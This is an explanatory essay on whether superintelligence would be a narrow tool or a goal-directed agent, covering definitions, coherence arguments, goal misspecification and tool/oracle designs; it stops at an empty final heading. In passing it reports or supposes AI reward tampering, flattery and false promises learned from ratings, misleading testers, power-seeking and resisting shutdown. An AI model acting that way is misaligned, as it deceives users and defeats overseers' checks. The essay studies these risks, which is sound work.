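# Which form superintelligence is likely to take: narrow expert systems or goal-directed agents, and the safeguards for each

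## What superintelligence means and how its possible forms differ

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human performance across virtually all domains. Writers disagree about what kind of system it would be. Some expect specialised systems that answer questions or solve set problems and have no aims of their own. Others expect agents, meaning systems that choose actions for their predicted outcomes. It might also be a large collective of limited systems that together have an ability no member has alone. The disagreement matters for safety because most proposed safeguards assume one of these forms.

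In a Gresham College lecture, Wilks (2019) traces the idea of superintelligence to the "ultraintelligent machine" that I. J. Good described in 1965 and to a warning that Alan Turing gave in 1951. Turing thought that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that they would still feel humbled.

### How high the bar is

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term as an intellect that far outperforms people at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest". *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an essay he wrote years earlier, sets a similar bar: the intellect must be far cleverer than the most gifted people in nearly all fields, among which he counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. Both definitions describe performance, and neither requires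 the system to have goals. The essay also explicitly leaves open how a superintelligence would be implemented.

The definition of superintelligence requires breadth so that it excludes pocket calculators, which beat everyone at arithmetic, and chess programs, which beat everyone at chess. A system that far exceeds people in only one domain is a narrow superintelligence, and several already exist.

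*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises his three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but faster, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence manages intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. The guide adds that these are really ways for intelligence to be better, and that systems could also differ in other ways, such as "goal directed vs. reflexive". Much of the dispute between those who expect tools and those who expect agents is about this last difference, which the three kinds do not cover.

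Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since proposed a stricter standard in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because a group with no such limit could in principle build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

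Genewein and colleagues name two systems that their definition excludes: AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Both are superhuman, but only in one domain. A single ASI could, however, consist of millions of copies of a model running in parallel. The higher standard matters because a system might outdo every individual scientist and still fall short of what a whole research field achieves in a decade.

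Behind this informal definition stands a formal one, the Legg–Hutter score, named after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It rates a system π by the reward it can expect to collect in every computable environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over all μ

V(μ, π) is the expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can compute this score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as inspiration. The score favors goal-directed agents more than Bostrom's wording does, because it treats every system as an agent collecting reward and many of the environments require long chains of action. A system that only answered questions would do badly in those environments unless a person carried out its advice.

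Between narrow systems and superintelligence there is a lot of ground, and the best-known scheme for dividing it up comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper that most people call *Levels of AGI*. They built a grid. One side is breadth, with a column for narrow systems and a column for general ones. The other is performance, measured against adults who have the skill in question:

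- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

Morris and colleagues classify AlphaGo and AlphaFold as narrow systems, rating AlphaGo Exceptional and AlphaFold Superhuman. They define artificial superintelligence as a system that is both general and Superhuman, and they list no examples. They rate a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks, so a system that excels at only some tasks gets a lower rating. In 2023, they rated the leading language models only Emerging. Three years later, Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI.

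Breadth is the harder dimension of the grid to measure. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks a test should contain and what share of them a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their framework, finds that existing benchmarks still don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Whether a system has reached "virtually all domains" is therefore a matter of judgement for now, and careful observers could disagree.

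### From hand-written rules to trained models

An expert system performs or advises on one kind of task. In the 1970s and 1980s, the term referred more narrowly to programs that applied rules programmers had learned from human specialists and written by hand. The standard example is MYCIN, developed at Stanford University. A physician answered questions about a patient with a serious infection, and the program applied several hundred if-then rules to the answers to recommend antibiotics.

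Victor Yu and colleagues published a blinded evaluation of MYCIN in 1979. Eight meningitis experts judged the treatments that MYCIN and nine human prescribers recommended for ten cases, without knowing who had recommended which. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five specialists on the Stanford faculty. The test was small, and MYCIN led the best specialist by only two of eighty judgements. Even so, a program that had no goals and could not prescribe anything had matched experts at recommending treatments. Morris and colleagues place simple rule-based programs at Emerging, the lowest level of AI in their grid, but based on this one trial MYCIN belongs well above that.

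Almost all prominent systems today learn their skills instead. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, explains how. At the core is a neural network, a mathematical structure made of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights slightly, a huge number of times, so that the network gets a better numerical score. What the score measures matters most, and two cases are relevant here.

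In training by prediction, a network is given a passage of text and assigns probabilities to the next word. Its score is higher the more probability it gave to the word that followed. Developers repeat this over a large fraction of all good-quality text. Because that text records people translating, calculating, arguing and writing software, the network must learn some of each skill to predict it well. Aguirre notes that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, developed many abilities this way that its trainers did not intend or foresee. The text is fixed in advance, so the network's guesses do not affect which word comes next.

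In reinforcement learning, the system takes an action, its situation changes, and it receives a numerical reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour leads to more reward over time. For a Go program, the reward can be a win at the end of the game, so a move scores well because of what it leads to, perhaps a hundred moves later. Developers train language models first on prediction and then with reinforcement learning, so a commercial chatbot is seldom only a predictor. This second stage rewards answers that people rate highly and tasks done well.

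The last ingredient is the scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and gives it memory, tools or permission to act. It can do this without changing the model's weights. In Aguirre's example, a scaffold for solving a mathematics problem has one copy of the model propose several solutions, a second check them and a third write up the result. Other scaffolds let a model search the web, edit documents or run programs. In the simplest kind of agent, the scaffold gives the model a task, carries out the step it proposes, returns the result and prompts it for the next step, until the task is finished.

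### Three properties inside one contrast

The distinction between narrow expert systems and goal-directed agents combines three separate distinctions, and a system can resemble an expert system on one and an agent on another.

The first property is breadth of ability, the narrow-to-general side of the grid. The second is goal-directedness, meaning whether the system chooses its actions because of the outcomes it expects. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute the exact test for this. Aguirre distinguishes several sources of goals. A goal may be the training objective itself, such as winning for a Go program. A user may supply it, for example by giving a chatbot a task. It may also arise within the system and relate only indirectly to what its developers trained it for.

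The third is freedom to act without a person's approval. Morris and colleagues have a separate scale for this, running from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as a fully autonomous agent. A tool automates small parts of a task that a person fully controls, while a consultant takes on something substantial, but only when a person calls on it. More capable systems make the higher levels feasible, but Morris and colleagues say that autonomy levels are "unlocked, but not determined" by progress in ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts it as a merit of the scheme that autonomy has its own scale and is not required for any level of performance or breadth. According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, developers can choose whether the user will be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, even when the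 system's abilities and surroundings are held fixed.

Morris and colleagues use "agent" for the top of an autonomy scale, while the sense defined above concerns how a system selects its actions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the field and found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI's definition stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"). The definition from Anthropic, another leading developer, stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools.

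With the three properties apart, familiar systems fall into different places.

| System | Breadth | Goal-directedness | Freedom to act without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Narrow: protein structures | None | None: it outputs a structure, and people decide what to do with it |
| A Go program | Narrow: one game | Yes, within the game | Picks its own moves, but can affect only the board |
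| A question-answering predictor | Broad | None intended | None: a person reads the answer and acts or does not |
| A current AI agent | Broad | Yes, on tasks that people set | Considerable, depending on the permissions in its scaffold |

The last row covers much present-day work. Genewein and colleagues' list of feats from 2026, for example, includes translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks.

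The third row is open to dispute. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems on autonomy, generality, goal complexity, and efficacy, meaning causal impact on their surroundings. The paper gives ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot without tools, an intermediate 3 out of 5 for goal complexity, above AlphaGo's 2, because the chatbot responds sensibly to a range of complicated requests. This score measures how complex a task the system can handle when asked, and leaves open whether it pursues anything unprompted. We can say little more than "none intended" about a predictor's goals from its design alone.

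Their grades also show that the properties are only loosely related. A Waymo self-driving car scores 2 for generality, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model with access to tools, scores 3. Yet the car scores higher than the language model on autonomy and efficacy, 4 to 3 on both, and the same on goal complexity. So a narrow system can be goal-directed and act autonomously in city traffic, where mistakes are hard to reverse. It is just as easy to build the opposite, a broad, goal-directed system whose scaffold holds every action until a person approves it.

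None of this proves that the properties stay separate at the highest levels of ability. Morris and colleagues themselves describe autonomy as correlated with ability, and it may turn out that no system reaches superhuman performance across all domains without pursuing goals of some kind. Aguirre's policy proposal depends on the properties remaining separable. He locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants developers to build powerful tools that avoid that combination.

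### Why the form matters for safety

The safeguards a system needs depend partly on its autonomy and its goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that a system restricted to one automated task may need only periodic review, whereas a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a means of overriding it. Complicated goals also make a system harder to evaluate. Evaluators can compare a program's document summaries with human ones, but when a system pursues a complicated objective over a long period, they may be unable to judge directly whether it behaved as people wanted. For such systems, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point to techniques for examining internal reasoning or for using layers of evaluation to extend human oversight.

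Safeguards that suit one form of superintelligence may not suit the other. Laboratory measurements are a good check on AlphaFold because it has no goal that passing would advance. The same kind of check is less useful for a system that could reach its goal sooner by misleading its testers. Work on giving a system good goals, in turn, doesn't apply to a protein predictor, where the main risk is how people use the output.

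A system's form can also change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model's profile can vary greatly with its environment and scaffold. Suppose a company judges a question-answering model safe because a person reads every answer before anyone acts on it. That judgement no longer applies once a customer connects the model to a web browser and a payment account.

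## What makes a system a goal-directed agent

An agent can be defined as a system that selects actions for their expected outcomes, but this definition is hard to apply. A thermostat turns on the heating and warms the room, but few people would say it expects to. A corporation seems to pursue profit, but its decisions come from committees that disagree. Researchers have proposed more exact definitions, and whether such cases count as agents depends on which one is used. The best-known theoretical argument for expecting agents depends on one of these definitions, while experiments on trained models often use others.

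### Three definitions and four hard cases

The classical definition comes from economics and decision theory. An expected-utility maximiser gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. For a lottery L, in which each outcome o has probability p(o):

U(L) = Σ p(o) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o

The numbers need not exist anywhere inside the system. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets them out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

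- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it likes some gamble between X and Z better than Y, and some other such gamble less than Y.

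*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this account but loosens it, because any real system can maximise utility only approximately. It names three conditions for agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system and the changes it can make in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers knowledge, learning and reasoning. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of it. They apply this idea in Scientist AI, their proposed alternative to agents.

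One test for goal-directedness is whether a system has an arbitrary preference. A program trained to classify images and rewarded only for accurate probabilities has no goal, because the data alone determine the best answer. If its developers count one class twice as heavily as another, the program has an arbitrary preference.

A third approach goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number. They choose a utility function that the system might be pursuing and work out how it would behave if it were, at every level of competence from random to perfect. Then they take the level that best fits the actual behaviour and compare its predictions with chance:

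G = max E[ Σ ( log P(d) − log(1/n) ) ]

P(d) is the predicted probability of the decision d that the system made, and n is the number of options the system had. The sum is over all the system's decisions, E is the average over its behaviour, and the maximum is over levels of competence.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, smells cheese on one side, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese also gives that side an 80 per cent chance, and its average log probability is −0.50. Predicting with a coin flip gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A system always scores zero for outcomes it cannot influence. In a small simulated world, the researchers also found that the score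 fell as they made the goal easier to reach, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying.

Applied to four hard cases, the definitions give different answers:

| Case | Expected-utility maximiser | Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence | Predictable from a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, trivially | Barely: a switch, a set temperature and almost no intelligence | Yes, close to the maximum for two options |
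| Chess program | Approximately, within the game | Goal-directed, because it prefers winning, but its affordances and knowledge stop at the board | Yes, with a higher maximum because it has more moves to choose from |
| Corporation | Not always, since votes can produce inconsistent preferences | Yes, on all three | Probably, for profit, but nobody can rerun its decisions to check |
| Chatbot | Only experiments can tell | Depends on its training and scaffold | Depends on which outcomes one measures |

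The thermostat's high score is less odd when compared with a chess program's. A chess position offers perhaps 35 legal moves, so a chess program could score up to about 3.6 per move, while the thermostat scores 0.69 per decision. But the score doesn't measure intelligence, and a thermostat is harmless however reliably it keeps a room at 20 degrees. For safety purposes, the three conditions are more useful for identifying agents, though there is no agreed way to measure them.

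Chatbots are the hardest systems to classify. According to Bengio and colleagues, a language model that has learned only to predict human text has no goals. Developers usually add some in the later stages of training. A scaffold can also add a goal without further training by writing it into the model's input. The model then produces what a person with that goal would plausibly have written.

Chatbots pose a different measurement problem. Any system whose behaviour is fixed gets the maximum score for goal-directedness with respect to its own actions, so a language model's score with respect to the text it writes means little. Researchers have to choose outcomes outside the text, and a poor choice can hide a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn against taking a low score as evidence that a system has no goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody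 can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by searching a model's internal states. If that is right, a developer could not certify through testing alone that a powerful model has no goals, and the assurance would have to come from how the developer built it.

### The coherence argument

Many people who expect superintelligence to be an agent have relied on what they call a coherence argument. It concerns dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In Thornley's reconstruction the argument runs:

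1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore one will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

People who use the argument typically add that such agents will look goal-directed, seek power and resources because these help with almost any goal, and resist shutdown.

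The usual illustration is a money pump. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. It owns A and has $100.

- A trader offers C in exchange for A. The system prefers C, pays $1 and has $99.
- The trader offers B in exchange for C. The system prefers B, pays $1 and has $98.
- The trader offers A in exchange for B. The system prefers A, pays $1 and has $97.

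It owns A again and is $3 poorer. After 33 rounds it has $1 left, although each swap gave it something it preferred. No assignment of utilities fits these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

Intelligent parties can end up with preferences like these. Suppose one company director ranks three sites A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three directors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the company put each swap to a majority vote, the trader could take its money even though every director's ranking is consistent.

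A system that plans ahead can avoid this simple pump. Suppose it knows that three offers will come and that a refusal ends the trading. It can work out that it would accept the last offer, so taking B means finishing with A and $97. It would rather keep C and $99, so it refuses B. A convincing argument must therefore work even against an agent that knows in advance what decisions it will face. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) adopts this standard and requires that such an agent still pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson offers arguments of this kind for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

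### Objections and replies

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that the conclusion is empty, because any system perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to anything else. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that even a creature that only twitches is an expected-utility maximiser by this definition. The system in the money pump might value trading in circles, in which case it is paying $3 for something it likes. According to *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the difficulty lies in what the utility function covers. Going round in circles is a waste if the function covers only states of the world, but no behaviour can be incoherent if it covers whole histories.

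Defenders of coherence arguments accept the mathematics. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but maintains that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Another reply is that when developers reward a system for results, going round in circles earns less reward, so training makes this behavior less common. The trained system will therefore probably have preferences about results, even if other utility functions are mathematically possible.

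This reply is persuasive, but it makes the argument depend on how developers train systems, and it does not apply to a system that learns only to predict a fixed body of text. AI Impacts defends a version that fits this better, in which systems are under pressure to become coherent because a system that already cares about something can get more of it by making its preferences consistent. A companion page, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, adds that this pressure may be too weak to matter and affects only things that already have preferences.

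Thornley disputes the premise about theorems and finds that none of those usually cited supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how the agent will respond.

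Thornley thinks that, of those assumptions, completeness is the one that fails. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you still have no preference, you have what he calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete. In principle, a trader could exploit this by getting you to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. You would end up a dollar worse off, even though you had no preference against either swap.

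Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. If you gave up the egg for the album, you refuse to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. He proves that the policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness without requiring the agent to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from the last one.

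Thornley needs to assume that such an agent's preferences would be transitive. Doody challenges this assumption in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, arguing that a plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences must give up transitivity if it accepts that one should not disprefer an option that never does worse than another. Thornley is right that no theorem proves what people claimed it did. But an agent with a few preferential gaps could still vigorously pursue the outcomes it does prefer, so his result offers little reassurance to someone worried about agents.

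Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, doubts that real systems will come close enough to the ideal. Maximising utility exactly is computationally intractable, so any physical system that pushes towards a goal is at best what Grace calls a pseudo-agent. Pseudo-agents lie on a spectrum with a thermostat at one end. A thermostat that also opens and closes the windows is further along, and a system that would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is much further along. Grace also describes weak pseudo-agents, which reliably promote some result without looking for new ways to do so. For example, one could build a house-tidying robot from a huge number of reflexes such as "if body is in hallway, move North". Nothing in such a robot would push it to become more coherent.

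Even a system that tries to make its preferences consistent may fail. Grace imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and lowers the value of oranges to match pears, but its preferences still form a cycle. Grace grants that such changes are probably rarer than ones that help.

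But a system can be dangerous without being perfectly consistent. Grace herself points out that people are only pseudo-agents, yet they "seem enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming". Nobody knows how consistent a system must be before its pursuit of a goal becomes dangerous, or how quickly training pushes systems toward that level of consistency.

### How training produces goals nobody specified

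Developers choose the score that training improves, but they do not write the goals that a network acquires in the process. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways these goals can differ from what the developers wanted.

Goal misspecification occurs when the score a system is trained to raise fails to capture what its designers intended. Suppose a company trains a support chatbot on customer ratings. Flattery and false promises raise ratings, so training strengthens both. Bengio and colleagues compare this to people finding loopholes in a law, because no set of instructions covers every case and anyone with a motive will look for the gaps. The better a system is at raising its score, the more it can exploit a small flaw in how the goal is worded.

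The other is goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the score is right. For example, developers might train a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward, so training cannot favour one over the other. The mouse passes every test in mazes of this kind, but if the cheese is moved, it may run straight to the empty corner. It still navigates skilfully, and its behaviour fits a goal, but not the one its developers intended. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the surroundings in this way might help to separate true goals from ones that only fitted the original data.

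A system trained with rewards could also engage in reward tampering, which means taking control of the mechanism that delivers the reward. Bengio and colleagues report that a leading developer saw one of its models try this and fail. Systems can also acquire goals through imitation. Human text describes many people who want to survive and who lie to get their way, and a model that predicts such text well can reproduce those tendencies.

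None of this guarantees an integrated goal structure, meaning goals that a system ranks against one another and that guide its behaviour consistently across tasks and over time. Training might equally leave a model with thousands of separate tendencies, each active in its own setting. Grace guesses that current methods produce something closer to her reflex-driven machine. Experiments could partly settle whether she is right.

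### Whether trained models have integrated goals

The main evidence for growing coherence comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and used the combined answers to estimate the probability that a model would prefer one outcome to the other.

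Next they tested whether a utility function could account for the choices. Each outcome x got an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), to allow for inconsistent answers. The model's probability of preferring x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one set of utilities predicts the choices well, the preferences are close to a single ranking.

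The fit improved steadily with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the money pump, compared with a quarter if the choices were random. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. In 20 two-step scenarios, they rated an intermediate state higher when it was more likely to lead to a good result, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. A simple statistical probe could also recover the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models.

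Some of the values were ones no developer would have asked for. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though asking it directly may produce a denial that it favours any country. Larger models, however, generally chose against outcomes that would give them power through physical force.

The study's main limitation is that it mostly measures stated preferences. Choosing between two sentences has no consequences for a model, and a good predictor of human text might also give consistent answers because people's opinions about such choices are fairly consistent. Mazeika and colleagues did check whether the utilities carried over to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility in just over 60 per cent of cases, so even they often chose a different one. The study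 is good evidence that large models rank outcomes, but much weaker evidence that the ranking governs what they do over a long task.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how models fail. If a model answers a question thirty times and picks the same wrong option every time, its error is bias, which is what consistent pursuit of a wrong goal would look like. If the wrong answers are scattered, the error is variance. They used the standard decomposition

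error = bias² + variance

and defined error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, for wholly consistent mistakes, to 1, for wholly inconsistent ones.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On all of these, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this, and they therefore compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were still substantially more incoherent in the long attempts, although accuracy was about the same.

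Model size had a mixed effect. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the incoherent share of the error stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. They also trained networks of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, which means they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

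That last result shows why incoherent errors are weak evidence that a system has no goals. A chess player who blunders at random still wants to win. Bias is defined only relative to a target, so Hägele and colleagues used tasks with known targets and measured how reliably models hit targets set by someone else. They also believe that the training objectives for these tasks were not badly misspecified. Where an objective is wrong, they expect more capable models to fail more consistently, because those models would be better at pursuing the wrong thing. They conclude that research on misspecified goals matters more, and that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. Results from question-answering and software repair tasks are not enough to support the conclusion about accidents.

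The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers to each question, which averages out the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. A model could have a stable ranking of outcomes on average and still act on it erratically in any one long task. Such a system might become more dangerous without acquiring new goals, by getting better at correcting its own mistakes. Averaging already reduces erratic variation. When Hägele and colleagues pooled up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number pooled and the bias stayed the same. Pooling is harder when a system acts in the world, because it usually can't go back and try the same step again.

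## Expert systems, tools, oracles and services

Advanced systems that should have no goals of their own are commonly called expert systems, tools, oracles or AI services. These names overlap, but each describes a different property. An expert system is limited to one kind of task. A tool computes and displays options and leaves the choice and the action to a person. An oracle only answers questions, possibly on any subject. An AI service uses bounded resources and time to deliver a bounded result for a task, and it may act in the world to do so.

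MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics, was an expert system, a tool, an oracle and a service, but a more powerful system may fit only one of these descriptions. A self-driving taxi is a service but not a tool, because nobody approves each turn of the wheel. A general question-answerer is an oracle but far too broad to be an expert system. People who expect such systems to be safe often also assume that a system without goals has no motive to influence anyone. Whether this is true of a particular system depends on how it selects its outputs, which is hard to infer from the four labels.

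### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the best-known account of tool AI when he criticised the Singularity Institute, which worked on how to build a safe superintelligent agent, for assuming that a general AI would have to be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (Karnofsky, 2012) uses Google Maps as an example. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes it can change the settings and get another. Google Maps is far better than Karnofsky at planning routes, but it has no goal that would be served by his following its advice, so it has no motive to trick him.

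He then describes an agent and a tool as two-step programs that differ only in the last step:

- Agent: calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. Then execute A.
- Tool: calculate which action A would maximise P, given D. Then show the user A, its likely consequences and other actions that score well.

A tool can be as intelligent as an agent because it does the same calculation. Wherever programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can have the software display its result instead of acting on it, and Karnofsky thought this was possible in nearly all modern software. Watson, an IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its top answers with a score for each. Karnofsky granted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

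Critics told Karnofsky that a tool needs data to score its options, and that gathering data is itself a kind of action. He replied that the tool takes its data set, D, as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can display that too, and people can decide whether to collect it.

The display step is harder for complex plans. A program can show a route on a map, but a plan to reform a country's health system has more consequences than anyone could read, so the program has to select which ones to show. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay arguing that competition will favour agents, repeats the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that the summary might omit a drawback people would care about, or present the plan in the most attractive light. People also check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

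Neural networks also make the calculation step harder to verify. When an AI agent is built from a language model, the scaffold usually carries out the actions the model chooses, so a developer can still change it to display those actions instead. But nobody wrote the model's calculation by hand, and a developer can't simply read the weights to confirm that the calculation ignores how the user will react.

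Google Maps also influences people without any motive to do so. Drivers follow its directions, and this changes the traffic. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that this can make driving in an area much worse, since a route that is quickest for one driver may be slow once everyone takes it. Karnofsky's argument doesn't rule out such harm, because he claims only that a tool will not choose what it displays in order to affect the user.

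### Bostrom's four types

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes four types of advanced system. Two more guides from the reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 15* and *Superintelligence 16*, cover them. Suppose a city wants less traffic congestion:

- An oracle only answers questions. Asked how to reduce congestion, it replies with a plan.
- A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. It retimes the traffic lights and stops.
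- A sovereign acts autonomously, possibly towards long-range objectives. It manages the city's traffic for years.
- A tool is a system whose designers did not intend it to behave in a goal-directed way. It simulates different timings and displays the results.

An oracle can be a tool internally, or an agent that can act only by answering. Karnofsky insisted that his tool was not an oracle because the writers he had read pictured oracles as agents, either trapped in a box or given carefully designed goals that made them want to answer helpfully. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute nevertheless classed such tools as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles" in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*.

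*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) shows that calling a system an "oracle" reveals little about how it works internally. An agentic oracle returns a response like any other oracle, but first it may break a goal into parts, query itself further, revise its plan and decide when to stop. It may also change files or databases. Someone who sees only the final answer might not know that any of this happened. A rule that a system may only answer questions therefore restricts its official output but not how it produces that output.

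According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom thinks each type could more or less imitate the others. An oracle can supply the blueprints for something a genie would have built, and a genie can describe what it is about to do and wait for approval. The types have much the same ultimate abilities, so the choice between them is about control. A genie seems more dangerous than an oracle, because an owner who has to physically contain it would do better to limit its access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead.

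There is no obvious way to rank these types of system by safety. The safety of an obedient system depends heavily on who gives the orders. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that owners could use an oracle selfishly or destructively, and that some answers might be dangerous in themselves. A sovereign with good goals could refuse a murderous command, but its designers would have to get those goals right in advance.

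Katja Grace, who wrote the guides, suggests two scales that separate the types better: how goal-directed a system is, and how much people continue to direct it. A system that directs itself less usually needs more direction from people. Grace describes an exception, which she calls an autonomous tool. It might continually read scientific papers and write popular books about them without supervision and without trying to bring about any particular result. She thinks this is plausible only for a limited range of tasks, where designers can provide all the necessary direction beforehand.

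### Drexler's AI services

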